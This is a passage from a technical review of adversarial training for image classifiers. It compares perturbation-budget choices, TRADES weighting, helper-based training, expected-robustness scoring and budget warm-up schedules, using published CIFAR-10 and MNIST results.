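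To measure the trade-off, you can train copies of one network on one dataset with the same recipe, giving each copy a different constant budget, such as every even value from 2/255 to 12/255. You then attack every copy in the same way at the same evaluated budget, and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The models that no other model beats on both form the fixed-budget frontier, along which higher clean accuracy always comes with lower robust accuracy.

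Which models are on the frontier between clean and robust accuracy depends on the attack budget used in evaluation. When Ding and colleagues attacked at 8/255, their PGD model trained at 8/255 had higher clean and robust accuracy than the one trained at 16/255, so only the first of the two is on the frontier. Under attack at 16/255, the model trained at 16/255 is more robust but still has lower clean accuracy, so both are on the frontier.

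The two robust accuracies at 8/255 are so close that another training run could reverse their order and put the model trained at 16/255 back on the frontier. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how large a difference must be to justify discarding a model.

Measuring robustness with a weak attack can put the wrong models on the frontier between clean and robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) tested GAIR-AT, which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, GAIR-AT had 67.27% accuracy against 20-step PGD, almost ten points more than ordinary adversarial training. Against AutoAttack it had only 46.41%, while ordinary adversarial training had 53.98% and also higher clean accuracy. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack would therefore remove GAIR-AT from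 the frontier.

Comparing a new method with the frontier is also fairer than comparing it with any single model. A method that gains two points of clean accuracy and loses one point of robust accuracy may do no better than training with a slightly smaller constant budget. Instance-adaptive adversarial training sets a separate budget for each image, and the paper introducing it claims that it beats the frontier.

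### The weight on the robustness term in TRADES

The budget is not the only control over this trade. TRADES has a second one, a weight on its robustness penalty.

Robust error is the sum of clean error, the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that some perturbation within the budget can flip. For the model that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255 and attacked at 8/255, these are 14.9% and 38.7%. For the model trained at 16/255, they are 31.1% and 22.8%. The totals are almost equal, but in the second model clean errors have replaced some of the boundary errors.

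TRADES replaces each part with a smooth quantity that training can reduce. In the form that *SORA* gives, with β for the weight, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are identical. The usual weight for CIFAR-10 is 6, and the inner attack is ten-step PGD that maximizes the divergence instead of the cross-entropy loss. The divergence has zero gradient at the unperturbed image, so the attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy.

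Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. With a weight of 1, the penalty is about twice the clean loss. With a weight of 6, it is about thirteen times as large, so training favours closer agreement between the predictions even if the clean one becomes less confident. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label. If the model misclassifies the clean image, the penalty is still lower when the model gives the same wrong answer under attack, and only the clean loss pushes it towards the right one.

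The weight β scales the penalty for a given shift in the prediction, while the budget ε limits which perturbations the penalty covers. If the budget is 4/255, the penalty does not cover perturbations of size 5/255, however large β is. Setting either β or ε to zero gives ordinary training.

For very small budgets, adjusting ε is nearly interchangeable with adjusting β. The divergence is zero at the clean image and cannot be negative, so for a smooth model it grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's size. Doubling ε therefore multiplies the worst divergence by about four, which changes the objective about as much as quadrupling β. For example, a β of 6 at a tiny budget would act like a β of 1.5 at twice that budget. The approximation fails once perturbations are large enough to change predictions substantially, as they can at 8/255. Beyond that point, only experiments can show whether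 varying ε and varying β give different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, a large convolutional network. A larger weight lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, so varying the weight traces a trade-off curve, as varying the budget does. They also tested a version of TRADES that multiplies each image's penalty by 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class under attack. This shrinks the penalty for images that the attack barely affects and up to doubles it for images that it overwhelms. The method's curve lay above the TRADES curve at every weight they tried, which suggests that using a single weight for all images, like using a single budget, loses some accuracy. Part of the gain came from softening the training labels. Without softening, the method reached 86.83% clean accuracy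 and 55.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES.

Figures from Gowal and colleagues allow a rough comparison between raising the budget and switching to TRADES. Without extra images, raising the budget from the standard 8/255 to 9.6/255 gained 1.01 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.25 points of clean accuracy, while switching to TRADES gained 1.11 and lost 2.11. With the extra images, the larger budget gained 0.36 points and lost 1.54, while TRADES gained 1.04 and lost 2.57. Per point of clean accuracy lost, the larger budget therefore gained more robust accuracy without the extra images, and TRADES gained more with them. Training with every TRADES weight at every budget, and scoring the models with AutoAttack, would properly test whether one control can replace the other.

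### Helper-based Adversarial Training

Both controls trade clean accuracy for robustness. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that part of this loss in clean accuracy is unnecessary. They found that adversarial training widens the margin along certain adversarial directions more than necessary. A model that has to withstand changes of 8/255 gains nothing on that test from a margin of 20/255, and moving the boundary that far from one image can leave another image on the wrong side of it.

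*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess but calls it only a partial cause of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

A smaller budget would shrink the excess margins, but it would also shrink margins that are already too short. Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) tries to limit only the excess. It needs an ordinary, non-robust model trained beforehand, and then handles each training image as follows:

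1. Find the perturbation δ that TRADES would use.
2. Double it to make a helper image, x + 2δ.
3. Ask the ordinary model to classify x + δ, and use its answer as the helper image's label.
4. Add the cross-entropy loss on the helper image, multiplied by a second weight γ, to the TRADES loss.

With a budget of 8/255, a pixel of 120 might move to 128 in the perturbed image and 136 in the helper. The TRADES penalty trains the model to keep its prediction at 128. The ordinary model has no robustness, so it will often misclassify the image at 128, and the helper loss then trains the new model to predict that wrong class at 136. Together, the two terms encourage a decision boundary between one and two budgets from the original image. If the ordinary model still classifies the perturbed image correctly, the helper carries the correct label and pushes the boundary outwards instead. *HALO* (2025),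 which uses HAT to build detectors for unfamiliar inputs, describes the same doubling and labelling.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli claim a notable gain in accuracy without a loss of robustness. Yang and colleagues compared HAT with TRADES on four datasets, averaging three runs of each, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

| Dataset | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust | HAT, clean | HAT, robust |
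|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.86% | 54.31% | 86.98% | 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.23% | 29.07% | 60.42% | 29.42% |
| SVHN | 91.62% | 51.06% | 91.72% | 51.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.92% | 88.19% | 92.10% | 87.93% |

The CIFAR-10 row supports the claim. On CIFAR-100, HAT lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy and gained a third of a point of robust accuracy, so it only moved along the trade-off. The SVHN differences are smaller than the standard errors of the TRADES results, and the Fashion-MNIST differences are tiny. These figures may understate how well HAT can perform, because Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and HAT has an extra weight to tune.

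HAT looks better with more data. A ResNet-18 trained with HAT on CIFAR-10 plus a million synthetic images had 86.09% clean accuracy and 55.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.46% and 54.22% for the stronger of two earlier TRADES recipes. With 500,000 extra real images, HAT improved clean accuracy by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by only 0.16.

These averages don't show accuracy on the worst class, which can fall even when the average rises. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, HAT raised average clean accuracy by about one point over TRADES but lowered clean accuracy on the worst class from 67.10% to 65.40%. Worst-class accuracy against ten-step PGD also fell, from 27.10% to 24.20%.

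HAT also trains the model to change its answer when the perturbation is twice the budget, even though a person would usually still see the original object. A user who expects occasional attacks above the evaluated budget should measure HAT's accuracy against those attacks before adopting it.

### Expected robustness

A frontier presents a choice but does not make it. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, proposed a single score, expected robustness, which averages accuracy over every attack size from zero to the evaluated budget:

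$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon\,d\epsilon$$

Here ε_g is the evaluated budget and Acc_ε is robust accuracy at budget ε. The integral is the area under the accuracy curve, and dividing it by ε_g converts it to an accuracy.

The score can also be computed from margins. An image with margin d is classified correctly under every attack smaller than d, so it contributes d/ε_g, up to a maximum of 1. At an evaluated budget of ε_g = 8/255, three images with margins of 0, 5/255 and 12/255 contribute 0, 5/8 and 1, and the expected robustness is their average, about 54%. Margin beyond the evaluated budget does not raise the score, and HAT is meant to remove this excess.

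In practice, people measure accuracy at a few attack sizes and join the points with straight lines, which is the trapezoidal rule. With measurements at 0, 4/255 and 8/255, it gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_0+2\,\mathrm{Acc}_{4/255}+\mathrm{Acc}_{8/255}}{4}$$

For the PGD model trained at 8/255, this weighted average is (85.14 + 2 × 67.73 + 46.47)/4, or 66.8%. For the one trained at 16/255, it is (68.86 + 2 × 57.99 + 46.09)/4, or 57.7%. The two models have nearly the same accuracy against attacks of size 8/255, but their averages differ by nine points because they also include clean images and smaller attacks.

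Too few measurements can distort the score. In one test by Ngnawé and colleagues, a network that identifies car models had 90.0% clean accuracy and 55.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. Averaging along a straight line between those two points gives 72.6%, but the reported expected robustness was 77.14% because accuracy stayed high for small perturbations and fell steeply for larger ones. Each measurement is also only as reliable as the attack used, and averaging does not correct for an attack that is too weak.

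The score assumes that attack sizes are spread evenly between zero and the evaluated budget. Ngnawé and colleagues defend this as a neutral choice when nobody knows how the model will be used, and suggest other distributions when the threat is better understood. The average becomes clean accuracy if every input is clean, and ordinary robust accuracy if every attack uses the full budget.

A determined attacker fits the second case better than the even spread. Someone able to change each pixel by 8/255 has little reason to stop at 2/255, unless larger changes are more likely to be noticed. An even spread better describes many attackers with different limits, or uncertainty about the limit.

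At an evaluated budget of 8/255, the assumption doesn't affect the choice between the two PGD models, because the model trained at 8/255 is more accurate at all three measured points and therefore under any weighting of them. The assumption matters when the accuracy curves cross. The TRADES model that Ding and colleagues downloaded for comparison had 84.92% clean accuracy and 52.92% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 85.14% and 46.47% for their own model trained at 8/255. If every input is either clean or attacked at 8/255, the TRADES model is the better choice once more than about 3.3% of inputs are attacked.

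The upper limit of the range being averaged can matter as much as the weighting. When the measurements that Ding and colleagues published are averaged from 0 to 16/255, the model trained at 8/255 still leads the one trained at 16/255, 47.4% to 45.9%. When they are averaged from 0 to 32/255, the model trained at 16/255 leads, 27.4% to 25.3%. Anyone who reports expected robustness should therefore choose the range before seeing the results and state it.

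Ngnawé and colleagues tried training for the score directly while fine-tuning pretrained models. At each epoch, they drew a new random budget between zero and the evaluation budget. This often gave poor accuracy except on easier datasets, probably because large budgets could occur early in training, before the model had learned its new task.

### Choosing a small budget for other reasons

Some users mainly want clean accuracy and a little robustness, so they choose a budget well below the conventional one. How much clean accuracy this preserves depends on the task.

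When a network trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy can fall fairly steadily as the budget grows. In *Make Some Noise*, clean accuracy for the single-step method N-FGSM fell from 91.48% to 63.18% over eight increasing budgets, dropping between three and five points at each step.

Adversarially fine-tuning a pretrained network can reduce clean accuracy more. Ngnawé and colleagues took two image networks with ordinary, non-robust pretraining and fine-tuned them this way on five datasets, at constant budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Even 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by as much as 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and at 4/255 the smallest loss was 10%. The ranking of tasks by clean accuracy also changed with the budget. One of the networks, ViT, scored 56.40% on dog breeds and 42.82% on bird species at 4/255, but 8.64% and 17.40% at 8/255, so a trial at one budget may not predict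 which tasks will have low clean accuracy at another.

They also fine-tuned image encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures to captions. The table shows clean accuracy after fine-tuning at two constant budgets, on everyday objects (Caltech256) and car models (Stanford Cars). ConvNeXt and ViT are network designs, and the first row is a ConvNeXt without CLIP pretraining.

| Network | Objects, 4/255 | Objects, 8/255 | Cars, 4/255 | Cars, 8/255 |
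|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 83.27% | 59.85% | 69.60% | 5.30% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 61.76% | 51.94% | 2.80% | 1.30% |
| CLIP ViT | 31.91% | 23.02% | 4.90% | 3.00% |

Halving the budget turned the ordinary ConvNeXt from a useless car classifier into a usable one. The CLIP encoders recovered about nine or ten points on everyday objects but almost nothing on cars. They can do much better at 4/255 when the budget starts at zero and rises during fine-tuning, so their failure here comes from applying the full budget from the start.

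A small budget may also serve a goal other than adversarial robustness, such as better accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs, or features that transfer well to a new task. The same procedure applies, but the plot should show accuracy on those photographs or the new task instead of robust accuracy at 8/255. The sweep should also include a budget of zero, because ordinary training may be best.

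## Raising the budget gradually when training from scratch

With a constant budget, a network faces the full attack from the first training step, before it can classify even clean images. A warm-up, or ramp, starts the budget at or near zero and raises it to the target over many epochs. The usual argument for a ramp is that a large budget gives an untrained network only weak gradients, so it may never get past predicting one class for every image. A ramp can prevent this collapse. Where constant-budget training already works, as it does at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the benefit is smaller and harder to separate from the effects of other changes to the training recipe.

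### Linear and cosine warm-up

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, tested a linear ramp and a cosine ramp. If d is the current epoch and D is the length of the schedule, the budgets are

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{lin}}(d)=(\epsilon_{\max}-\epsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}+\epsilon_{\min}$$

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{cos}}(d)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\right)(\epsilon_{\max}-\epsilon_{\min})+\epsilon_{\min}$$

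The schedule then clips the result to the range from zero to the target. Despite its name, ε_max is the value the formula would reach at epoch D without clipping, not the largest budget used in training. Setting it above the target makes the ramp end before epoch D.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set ε_min to 0, ε_max to 16/255 and the target to 8/255. Both ramps then reach the target halfway through the schedule and stay there. If the schedule spans a full run of 200 epochs, the budgets are as follows, in units of 1/255:

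| Epoch | Linear | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 75 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 150 | 8.0 (clipped from 12.0) | 8.0 (clipped from 13.7) |

The cosine ramp stays low for longer and then climbs faster. Over the whole run, the budget averages 6/255 for the linear ramp and about 5.5/255 for the cosine ramp. For MNIST, with a target of 0.4 and 100 epochs of training, ε_max is set to 0.8 for the linear ramp and 0.6 for the cosine ramp, so the linear ramp reaches the target at epoch 50 and the cosine ramp at about epoch 61.

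The attack's step size has to suit the current budget. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the budget, so the step size was 0.5/255 at a budget of 2/255 and 2/255 at the full 8/255. With a fixed step size of 2/255, a single step would have moved a pixel from its original value to the edge of the 2/255 budget.

Another option is to keep the step size fixed and run fewer steps while the budget is small, which saves computation. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) compared the two options on Kuzushiji, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The setting was unusual because each training label was a class that the image did not belong to. Accuracy was similar, but changing the number of steps made some runs unstable.

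### Separating the ramp from restarts and ensembling

Liu and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results with periodic adversarial scheduling, which combines a ramp with restarts and an ensemble. It divides the 200 epochs into three periods, which end at epochs 100, 150 and 200. At the start of each period, the learning rate returns to its initial value and the budget returns to zero, and both schedules are shortened to fit the period. In a period of 50 epochs, the linear ramp takes 25. A copy of the model is saved at the end of each period, and the three copies make predictions together as an ensemble. This requires no extra training compute, but classifying an image means running three networks instead of one.

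Liu and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The table gives their error rates for a ResNet-18 evaluated at a budget of 8/255. The attacks are the two versions of Auto-PGD, with 100 steps each, and Square Attack.

| Training | Budget | Clean error | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | Constant | 18.62% | 57.26% | 56.60% | 50.59% |
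| Single run | Cosine | 18.43% | 56.16% | 55.77% | 49.60% |
| Single run | Linear | 18.55% | 55.69% | 55.45% | 49.66% |
| Restarts and ensemble | Constant | 21.00% | 50.29% | 50.98% | 46.84% |
| Restarts and ensemble | Cosine | 19.90% | 49.71% | 50.54% | 46.19% |
| Restarts and ensemble | Linear | 20.26% | 49.73% | 50.68% | 46.47% |

In a single run, the linear ramp lowers robust error under the cross-entropy attack from 57.26% to 55.69%. This 1.6-point improvement is probably real, since the standard deviation across runs is below 0.2 points. Restarts and ensembling help much more, lowering the error to 50.29% with a constant budget. Adding either ramp then lowers it only to about 49.7%. Under the ratio loss, which is the stronger attack on the ensembles, the ramps improve the result by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Combining restarts, ensembling and a ramp gains about 7.5 points over a single run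 with a constant budget under the cross-entropy attack, but nearly all of that gain is available without the ramp.

Part of the gain from ensembling may be an artefact of the attacks. Ding and colleagues caution that researchers have studied attacks on ensembles less than attacks on single models, so standard attacks may be less effective against ensembles. Under Square Attack, which does not use gradients, restarts and ensembling lower the error by 3.8 points instead of 7.

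Reduced overfitting could explain part of the ramp's gain. The single-run figures come from the model after epoch 200, and robust accuracy on test images often peaks earlier and then falls. The constant-budget model trains at 8/255 for all 200 epochs, while the ramped models do so for about half of them, which gives them less time to overfit at the full budget. Stopping the constant-budget run early might give a similar benefit. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) describes early stopping as a general strategy and gives as an example the original TRADES code, which lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76.

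*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* also raised the budget linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs on a WideResNet-34-10, and described the effect as limited. Those ramps were much shorter than the 100 epochs that Liu and colleagues used, which may explain some of the difference. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ding and colleagues raised the budget from zero to 8/255 over 50 epochs, and their model gained 0.5 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy compared with training at a constant budget.

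The effect of the ramp also depends on the network. Liu and colleagues also trained a VGG, an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, and the linear ramp lowered its clean error from 28.25% to 23.56%. Its robust error under the ratio loss fell from 58.65% to 58.39%, which is within the spread between runs. With restarts and ensembling, the ramp lowered clean error from 28.33% to 21.88% and robust error from 56.56% to 55.63%.

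Gaining 4.7 points of clean accuracy with no measurable loss of robustness is worthwhile. But the result does not establish that the gradual rise was responsible, because a ramp also lowers the average budget, and a somewhat smaller constant budget would have raised clean accuracy too. Liu and colleagues did not compare the VGG with models trained at a constant budget of, say, 6/255 or 7/255.

### Where a constant budget fails

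On CIFAR-10, a ramp helps most clearly at 24/255, where the constant-budget model of Ding and colleagues had collapsed. Their work on margins had led them to expect a ramp to help, because training reliably protects an image's margin only while the budget is no larger than that margin, and most margins are close to zero early in training. They therefore started the budget at zero and raised it linearly over 50 epochs. For a target of 24/255, the budget grows by about 0.5/255 per epoch and passes 8/255 at around epoch 17.

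| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| Ramp to 16/255 | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 6.54% |
| Constant 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| Ramp to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |

With a target budget of 24/255, the ramp raised clean accuracy from near chance to 58.36% and accuracy at 8/255 to 41.13%. With a target of 16/255, where training at a constant budget already worked, the ramp raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered accuracy at 16/255 by one point.

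The collapsed model and the rescued one score almost the same in the last column, so that column doesn't show this improvement. A test of a large target budget therefore also needs to measure clean accuracy and accuracy under several smaller attacks.

Although raising the budget gradually makes training at 24/255 work, 24/255 is still not a good budget. The ramped model has the highest accuracy in the table at 16/255, but it beats the model trained at a constant 16/255 by only one point, and its clean accuracy is ten points lower than that model's.

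Liu and colleagues found that the main benefit of raising the budget gradually on MNIST, at a budget of 0.4, was a wider choice of learning rates. They trained a small convolutional network with the Adam optimiser at several fixed learning rates. Raising the budget gradually made training faster when the learning rate was small and prevented it from diverging when the rate was large.

Gradually raising the learning rate, a standard practice in deep learning, was not a substitute for gradually raising the budget. Liu and colleagues kept the budget at 0.4 and increased the learning rate over the first ten epochs to 0.0001, 0.0003 or 0.001, with five runs of each. The lowest rate gave worse results than raising the budget gradually. Results at the other two rates varied widely, and some runs failed to converge.

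The ramps gave better models even at a learning rate that suited the constant budget. Clean error fell from 1.56% to 1.08% with the cosine ramp and 1.06% with the linear one. Under Square Attack, robust error fell from 19.58% to 16.78% with the cosine ramp and 17.05% with the linear one. Under Auto-PGD, the ramps lowered the error by 0.8 to 1.5 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.2 to 1.6 points, so those gains are less certain. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found more errors than Auto-PGD on all three models. This is unusual and suggests that the models' gradients are misleading, so the Square Attack figures are safer to use.

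Narrow networks benefited most from the gradual increase. Liu and colleagues varied the number of channels in the MNIST network, which normally has 32 and 64 in its two convolutional layers, and kept the rest of the design the same. With a quarter or an eighth as many channels, training at a constant budget of 0.4 failed to converge, but both ramps still produced competitive models. So these small networks could represent a robust classifier, but constant-budget training failed to find one.

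### Raising the budget until the loss jumps

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, had more trouble with constant budgets on MNIST and could not reduce their network's adversarial training loss at budgets above about 0.35. Their learning rate of 0.001 was ten times the one that worked best for Liu and colleagues with a constant budget, although they report that other learning rates, optimisers and network designs made little difference.

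Two attempted remedies are iterative adversarial training and extended adversarial training. The iterative method starts at zero and adds 0.01 to the budget each epoch, so it reaches 0.4 after 40 epochs. It does not need a target in advance, because one can keep raising the budget until the training loss suddenly jumps. The extended method trains at an ordinary constant budget, then continues for five epochs at a larger one. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under a 200-step PGD attack.

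| Training | Clean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then five epochs at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Gradual rise from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

Both remedies worked, and the gradual rise did better by one point. The 91% accuracy at 0.4 may overstate robustness, even though Shaeiri and colleagues report that stronger PGD attacks and gradient-free attacks did not break their models at that budget. Liu and colleagues' ramped models also had about 91% accuracy at 0.4 against 100-step PGD, but only 83% against Square Attack.

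When Shaeiri and colleagues continued training from a budget of 0.3 to 0.5, the model had 80% accuracy against the attack used in training. This figure was misleading, because no classifier can beat guessing on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. A PGD attack with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations lowered the accuracy to 30%, and one that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to defeat the coarse attack used in training, so a training loss that stays low as the budget rises is not enough to show that the model can handle the larger budget.

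Shaeiri and colleagues tried raising the budget gradually on CIFAR-10, using linear and exponential schedules on a ResNet-50 with various settings, but the models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. They give no figures for these runs, so it is hard to say why their result differs from that of Ding and colleagues, who raised the budget successfully. The two groups used different networks and training recipes, and neither tested the other's schedule.

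Continuing from a model already trained at 8/255 did work on CIFAR-10, at least by their measure. The table again shows results under 200-step PGD, and its first row comes from a published model.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then five epochs at 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then five epochs at 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

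Training for five epochs at 16/255 raised accuracy at that budget by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12. Going straight to 32/255 was a poor choice because the resulting model was worse than the middle one at every attack size except 32/255.

### A ramp to 16/255 that allows for changed labels

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, some attacks start to make a CIFAR-10 image look like another class. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, show a frog that begins to resemble a deer at this budget. Ordinary adversarial training would still require the label "frog". Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, raises the budget gradually and softens this requirement for images that would look different to the "oracle", a person viewing the altered image.

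For a target of 16/255 and 110 epochs, the schedule runs as follows:

1. For about the first 27 epochs, the budget stays at 4/255, a quarter of the target, and the attack takes five steps instead of the later ten to save time.
2. From then on, the budget rises in a straight line. It passes 8/255 at epoch 55 and reaches 16/255 only in the last epoch.
3. Until the budget reaches 12/255, at around epoch 82, training uses a TRADES-style loss on all images.
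4. Above 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of attack, one that allows the image to look like another class and one that discourages it.

For the attack that may change the apparent class, the method also finds a perturbation at an even larger budget, such as 24/255. The training target is a weighted average of the model's predictions on the clean image and on this heavily altered one. Suppose the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 on the altered one. If the clean prediction has a weight of 0.8, the target for "frog" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which allows the model to become less certain as the frog starts to look like a deer.

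The other attack raises the classification loss while keeping the image visually close to the original. It measures closeness with LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's internal features and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well.

The next table compares this method with constant budgets, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AWP is a version of TRADES that also shifts the weights to increase the loss before each update, which is meant to make the model less sensitive to small weight changes. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues preferred Square Attack because its perturbations are less likely to change what a person sees.

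| Method | Training budget | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Constant 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 26.47% |
| PGD | Constant 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 32.25% |
| TRADES | Constant 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | Constant 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 18.87% |
| AWP | Constant 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 28.51% |
| AWP | Constant 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 24.16% |
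| Oracle-Aligned | Ramp to 16/255 | 80.24% | 51.40% | 31.16% |
| Oracle-Aligned, without the two special attacks | Ramp to 16/255 | 77.16% | 50.49% | 32.01% |

Doubling the constant budget made TRADES and AWP worse on every measure, including accuracy under attacks at 16/255. PGD improved against those attacks but lost 16 points of clean accuracy. The ramped method kept the clean accuracy of a model trained at 8/255 and came within about a point of PGD's score at 16/255.

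Addepalli and colleagues do not include a run that removes only the ramp, but the last row gives a rough idea of its effect. Without the special attacks, the method is close to ordinary AWP training on a rising budget, and it beats AWP at a constant 16/255 by 5.5 points of clean accuracy and 9.6 points under GAMA. The two runs also differ in other ways, such as the larger perturbation that the ramped run uses in AWP's weight-shifting step. Removing that change from the full method lowered accuracy under GAMA by only 0.9 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 9.6-point gap, and the ramp probably accounts for much of it. Adding the special attacks raises clean accuracy by 3.1 points and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 0.9 points.

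The full method was also more accurate than AWP under attack on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 58.04%, compared with 56.17% for AWP, with almost the same clean accuracy. Against a combination of Square Attack and another gradient-free attack at 16/255, its accuracy was 35.31%, compared with 30.87% for AWP. Training took about as long as with AWP.

### Starting with clean images

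The simplest schedule is ordinary training followed by adversarial training at the full budget. Gupta, Dube and Verma call this delayed adversarial training in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* and use it mainly to save time. Each PGD step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network. On their hardware, training a WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs took 2.2 hours with clean images and 14.7 hours with a ten-step attack.

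Some researchers argue that most of the early attacks in adversarial training are wasted. To test this, they trained a network adversarially, saved its weights along the way, and attacked the finished model with adversarial examples made for the earlier versions. The finished model classified examples from the first epochs almost as accurately as clean images. Attacks only became effective once they were made for versions whose weights had nearly settled.

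Their method trains on clean images until the training loss stops changing much, which it checks by comparing the latest loss with the average over a set number of earlier epochs. It then switches to PGD training at the full budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy in the table is against ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network and dataset | Training | Hours | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28x10, CIFAR-10 | Regular | 14.7 | 86.8% | 48.5% |
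| WideResNet-28x10, CIFAR-10 | Delayed | 7.8 | 87.9% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Regular | 6.8 | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Delayed | 3.7 | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Regular | 2.5 | 73.8% | 37.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Delayed | 1.6 | 72.8% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Regular | 6.9 | 44.2% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Delayed | 4.0 | 46.6% | 15.2% |

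Judging from these times, the WideResNet must have switched to adversarial training at around epoch 86 of 155. The saving of a third to a half of the training time is the most dependable result, while the gains in accuracy are less consistent. ResNet-18 gained 3.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its lead shrank to 0.5 points when Gupta and colleagues stopped both kinds of training early, which suggests that the delay had mostly reduced overfitting. With early stopping, the WideResNet's lead grew to 4.4 points and the ResNet-50 fell slightly behind regular adversarial training. Gupta and colleagues also tested PGD with up to 100 steps and attacks made on other copies of the network, but not AutoAttack.

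Switching too late can hurt accuracy. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, switching at epoch 102 or 120 lowered both clean and robust accuracy because the learning rate was by then too small for the network to adapt to the attacks.

Clean training may not be enough preparation for a very large budget. Shaeiri and colleagues found that training at large budgets worked when it started from an adversarially trained model, but not from an ordinary trained one. The success of delayed training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 does not contradict this finding, because a constant budget also works there.

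A reduced budget can also replace the clean phase. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) introduces a method that trains with a budget of 4/255 and attack steps of 1/255 until epoch 80, then gives each image its own budget. According to the paper, the first phase limits the loss of clean accuracy that larger budgets usually cause.

### Ramps in training for provable robustness

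There is a further reason to start with a small budget when training for provable robustness. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, represents each pixel as a range of possible values and calculates the range that every later value in the network could take. It then trains on the worst output within those ranges, which is guaranteed to be at least as bad as anything an attack within the budget can cause.

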